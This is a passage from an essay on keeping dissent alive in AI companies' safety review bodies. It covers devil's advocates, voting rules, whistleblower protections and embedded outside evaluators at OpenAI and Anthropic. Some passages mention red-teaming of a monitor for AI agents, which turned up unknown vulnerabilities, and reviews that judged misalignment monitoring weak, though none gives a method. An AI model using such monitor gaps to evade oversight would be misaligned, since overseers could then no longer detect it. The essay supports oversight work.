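3. *The body will consider fewer alternatives.* Unknown. In 2026 OpenAI slowed one model, cancelled another and paused some of its training, so somebody there was considering alternatives to launching on schedule. It isn't public whether the reviewers proposed any of them or only approved what managers had already chosen.
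4. *The remaining members will censor themselves more because they have become closer.* Unknown at OpenAI, and contradicted at Anthropic in the limited sense that senior staff publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned. Korbak and colleagues do describe people at OpenAI as afraid to speak, but they attribute this to the dismissals. If they are right, the silence is real but Janis's explanation for it is wrong.
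5. *The body will consult fewer outside experts.* Contradicted at OpenAI up to September 2026, at least for the company as a whole. It brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, let the US government examine Astra before its release, and on September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. What has happened since is unknown. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors can see, and the company has said that it is working more with outside testers.
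6. *The body will block fewer launches.* Contradicted at OpenAI up to September 2026 on a simple count, since all the delays and the cancellation known to the public came after the board lost three of the directors who had opposed Altman. But nobody has published a count from before 2023, and the models have become more dangerous, so the company ought to be stopping more of them. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the news of the October dismissals, so that decision can't show how its reviews work without those three researchers.

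## How to restore disagreement after dissenters have left

An organisation can start repairing a review body without knowing exactly how much harm its dissenters' departure did. The remedies below run from those management can carry out alone to those that need outside organisations or the law. Nobody has tested any of them on a safety body that had just lost a member, so the evidence comes from experiments and other kinds of committee.

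### Refill the seat with a real sceptic

The simplest remedy is to give the empty seat to someone who already disagrees with the remaining members. Asking an existing member to play devil's advocate is quicker and annoys fewer people, but it seems to work less well than dissent from someone who believes the objection.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a minority member who sincerely held an opposing view with three kinds of devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate privately disagreed, and some did not know the advocate's private view. The sincere minority member led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did.

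A devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument still did less good than someone who made it outside the role. So a company with only one sceptic left should probably not make the sceptic its official devil's advocate, because colleagues may start to treat that person's sincere objections as part of the job. In an earlier experiment that Nemeth and colleagues describe, devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed, so appointing one could also make a review body more confident in a bad launch.

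Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied this tendency in 201 employees and managers rather than students. They formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option or one person disagreed with the other two, and they had some groups use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement prevented the bias better than a devil's advocate did, and members' confidence in their choice helped to explain the difference.

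Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised a plan than when they had only an expert's recommendation. Later experiments were less favourable to devil's advocates, but the results are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic at all and the later experiments compared one with a real dissenter. A devil's advocate is probably better than no critic but worse than a real dissenter.

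An organisation can also combine real dissent with a devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two options over several decisions, to see whether they would keep backing a losing choice. Groups backed the losing choice less when their members had disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. The role may therefore work best where some members already have doubts, since it gives them a chance to speak.

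A review body filling a dissenter's seat can easily choose someone who differs from the other members in background but not in opinion. Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that presidents' cabinets mix men and women of different ethnic groups who all hold much the same views, because presidents choose people for loyalty. One way to avoid this is to ask candidates which of the last ten launches they would have delayed, and to check their answers against anything they wrote at the time.

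The main drawback of appointing a new voting member is the delay, since a good candidate may take months to find and longer to learn the product. OpenAI has used this remedy once, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board committee. But a new member doesn't replace the departed staff who kept the body informed, so the organisation has to fill those jobs too.

### Write the case against the launch

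While a dissenter's seat is empty, a written case against the launch is a reasonable substitute. Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After the firm has chosen a stock to buy, it insists that someone spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thought this was about as close to authentic dissent as a group could get without a dissenter. The evidence is one expert's opinion of one firm's practice, not an experiment, but the exercise takes only a few days of one person's work.

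An AI model could write such a case in minutes. In 2024, Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested language models as devil's advocates in groups that were making decisions with the help of another AI system's recommendation. When the devil's advocate argued against that recommendation, groups seemed to get better at judging when to rely on it, and members didn't feel they had much more work. This applies only indirectly to review bodies, because the groups' problem was trusting a machine too much rather than being afraid to contradict a colleague.

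A model has no career to lose, so it can raise an objection that employees are afraid to raise. But if Nemeth is right that dissent works because the speaker believes it, a model told to object should have the same weakness as any other devil's advocate. It may also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by the company's own model, Claude, of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Such a review might catch gaps in the argument, but it can't replace a human sceptic when the question is how far to trust models like Claude.

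### Change how the meeting runs

The easiest change to a meeting is to have members write down their votes before anyone speaks. In a 1955 variation on Asch's line-judging experiment, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people who wrote down their own answers before hearing the others followed a mistaken majority much less often, even if nobody else would see what they had written.

A secretary should collect the written votes, each with the fact that most influenced it, and the group should discuss those facts before hearing and discussing the votes. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences at the outset paid less attention to later evidence and made worse decisions as a result. The process takes perhaps half an hour. People who have committed themselves in writing may become stubborn, so members should be free to change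 their votes at the end.

The leader should speak last. This has better support than any other change to the meeting, because experiments on groupthink consistently found that directive leaders narrow the discussion. It may not help if everybody already knows what the leader wants, in which case the leader can stay away from the first discussion, as Janis also recommended.

Janis also proposed a "second chance" meeting, where members who have provisionally agreed return to voice any remaining doubts. Researchers have hardly tested this, but it is sensible. A few days' gap, which Thiokol's engineers never had, gives a worried member time to look for an ally or run another analysis. To limit the delay, a body could hold the second meeting only for launches that come close to a danger threshold.

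Finally, members who still disagree can write a minority opinion, which goes unedited to whoever makes the final decision. NASA's dissent procedure works roughly this way. The possibility of a written dissent may also restrain the majority, as Cross and Tiller suspected it did on appeals panels. But a written warning that turns out to be right is strong evidence against the company in a lawsuit, so its lawyers may press members to express their doubts aloud instead, and a board that wants written dissent will have to overrule them.

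### Make a delay easier to get than an approval

Better meetings won't help much if the body can still reinterpret its standard after seeing the results. In a 2005 study, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. People tended to decide that whatever qualifications the man had were the important ones, but this bias disappeared if they had committed to the criteria before learning about the candidates. Reviewers who want a launch could similarly decide that the tests the model passed were the ones that mattered.

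A threshold set in advance still needs someone to judge whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for this danger since its previous risk report. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold as models change, but the people who revise it shouldn't be waiting to launch a model that is close to it.

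The rule should also delay the launch if the reviewers can't agree, so that the dissenter doesn't bear the burden of proof. The project team should have to meet the agreed standard, but it needn't prove that nothing can go wrong, since no product could pass that test.

A body can also require fewer votes to delay a launch than to approve it. In the earlier example of a five-member committee, letting two members block a launch stopped most of the unsafe launches but also about 14 of 90 safe ones. Those false alarms do far less harm if two votes can impose only a short delay. If each delay lasted two weeks, they would total 28 weeks over 90 safe launches, or about two days per launch. A longer delay could then require a majority.

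Requiring more votes for approval can also change the discussion. In 1983 Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington published a study of 69 mock juries that all saw the same murder trial. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for 138 minutes on average, compared with 75 minutes for those that needed only eight of twelve votes. Small factions also participated more when the others needed their votes. But a unanimity rule can put a lone holdout under heavy pressure to give in, and like a single-member veto, it lets one person's false alarm block a launch.

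### Protect the people who object

A new sceptic will not be much use if management can remove them the following year. A fixed term with removal only for cause, such as misconduct or repeated absence, would prevent this. A single term of about four years may be better than a renewable one, because the Chinese directors who still needed reappointment dissented less. However, a fixed term also makes it harder for the organisation to remove a member who does the job badly, including one who approves everything.

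Such protections can be written into a charter and still fail in practice. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that central banks with more legal independence tended to have lower inflation in industrial countries. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. It is therefore useful to check how long members of a review body have actually served, whatever its charter says about their terms.

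Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee decides it needs to pay them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have the same right. Two or three technical staff who reported only to the committee would cost very little compared with training a model. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish figures on the committee's funding, staff and access to technology, so that outsiders can track them over time.

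The informants need protection too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause for what they believe, even if they turn out to be wrong. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

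Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports and pass them to their officers and directors at least every quarter. The channel may help a review body more than the ban on retaliation, because the information doesn't have to go through the team that wants to launch. But quarterly reports could still reach directors too late, since a company sometimes launches several models in a month.

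The law has large gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A researcher who thinks a test is too weak, or who wants two more weeks, may not qualify for protection. The law protects reports to officials and managers but not to journalists or outside safety groups. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, so the law might not have helped him even if his account is correct. The law also doesn't protect outside directors, because they are not employees.

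In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take very little effort, and it would let the company enforce its confidentiality rules without frightening employees who had followed them.

### Bring in outsiders who can see the evidence

An outside evaluator can disagree with a company without risking a promotion there, and can tell a review body things it used to hear from the dissenters who left. But most outside testers have had only limited access to models, usually shortly before release. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for evaluators who work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

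Even one outsider can find something important, but a short visit with restricted access leaves a lot unexamined. In March 2026, METR had one person spend three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, and that person found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

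METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there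 were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report but rejected much of its reasoning, and explained what would make the conclusion fail as models improved. A review body loses this kind of disagreement when its sceptics leave. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. The review came out three months after the date the assessment covered, so it could influence later launches but not the ones it was about.

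### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

Both companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to doing so. In October it gave six METR staff this kind of access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

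OpenAI announced its programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Their access is considerably narrower than Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms, including those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

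| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, in an ongoing arrangement | Similar to an employee's | Some sensitive information, but not the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
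| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests of their alignment | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Outside reviewers' access to employees may matter most after dissenters have left, because an employee who is afraid to object in a meeting might talk to an outsider. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A frightened employee is unlikely to use that channel. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

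Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but lets the company hold back doubts that never got into a test report. Apollo may at least reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Korbak thinks the company is quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a more generous view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and it is easy to agree with. The programme falls short of the promise, but OpenAI chose credible organisations and nobody forced it to let them in.

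Under one of Transluce's terms, the SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. This is promising because it gives the committee's part-time directors at least one technical source that doesn't go through management. The arrangement covers only one part of OpenAI's safety work for six weeks, but the company could easily give every outside evaluator the same right.

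Readers outside the company see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe the important redactions. Anthropic's reason was fair, but outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

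Payment can also weaken an outside evaluator's independence. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has admitted pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with that much at stake has the same reason to please its client as a commercial research review board. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for future access.

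Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly, and want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to a body such as the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but didn't use it. A review body that has lost its own sceptics should probably use such a power routinely.

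So far these arrangements are mostly voluntary. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law, SB 315. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework, so an auditor might discover that a developer had skipped a review its framework called for. But a compliance audit can't establish whether the framework is strict enough, and the company will choose and pay the auditor. The requirement also takes effect too late to address the departures of 2026.

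### When more dissent does harm

Even sincere disagreement can do harm. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled studies of workplace teams in 2003 and found that teams with more disagreement about their work performed worse (a correlation of −0.23). The correlation for personal conflict was similar (−0.22). These results are a serious challenge to the view that a review body should simply argue more.

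A larger meta-analysis of 116 studies, published by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn in 2012, softened the result. It found almost no average link between disagreement about the work and performance, though personal conflict still did harm. Disagreement about the work had better results in top management teams and in groups where it didn't turn into personal conflict. A review body is probably more like a management team than a production line, since it mainly produces decisions. These findings are also correlations, and poor performance may cause some of the disagreement, because a failing team has more to argue about.

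Structured criticism can make people less willing to work together, even when it improves their decisions. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that sought consensus. The groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. A body that has just lost several members could therefore lose more if it handles the new arguments badly. A chair who stops personal attacks early is as important as a sceptic.

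Delay can also harm people outside the organisation. If a safe medical product launches a month late, patients go without it for that month, and a cautious AI company may fall behind a careless one. If most objections turn out to be false alarms, managers may start overruling them automatically, and members will learn that objecting is futile.

A review body can check whether it has become too cautious by recording what each delay uncovered. Suppose an unsafe launch would do ten times as much harm as a needless delay. A delay is then worthwhile if it has at least a one in eleven chance of preventing an unsafe launch, so the policy could be worthwhile even if most delays were false alarms. Ten fruitless delays in a row would be weak evidence of too much caution, because a body whose delays were useful one time in eleven would have such a run about 39% of the time. That chance falls below 5%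 only when the run reaches 32 delays.
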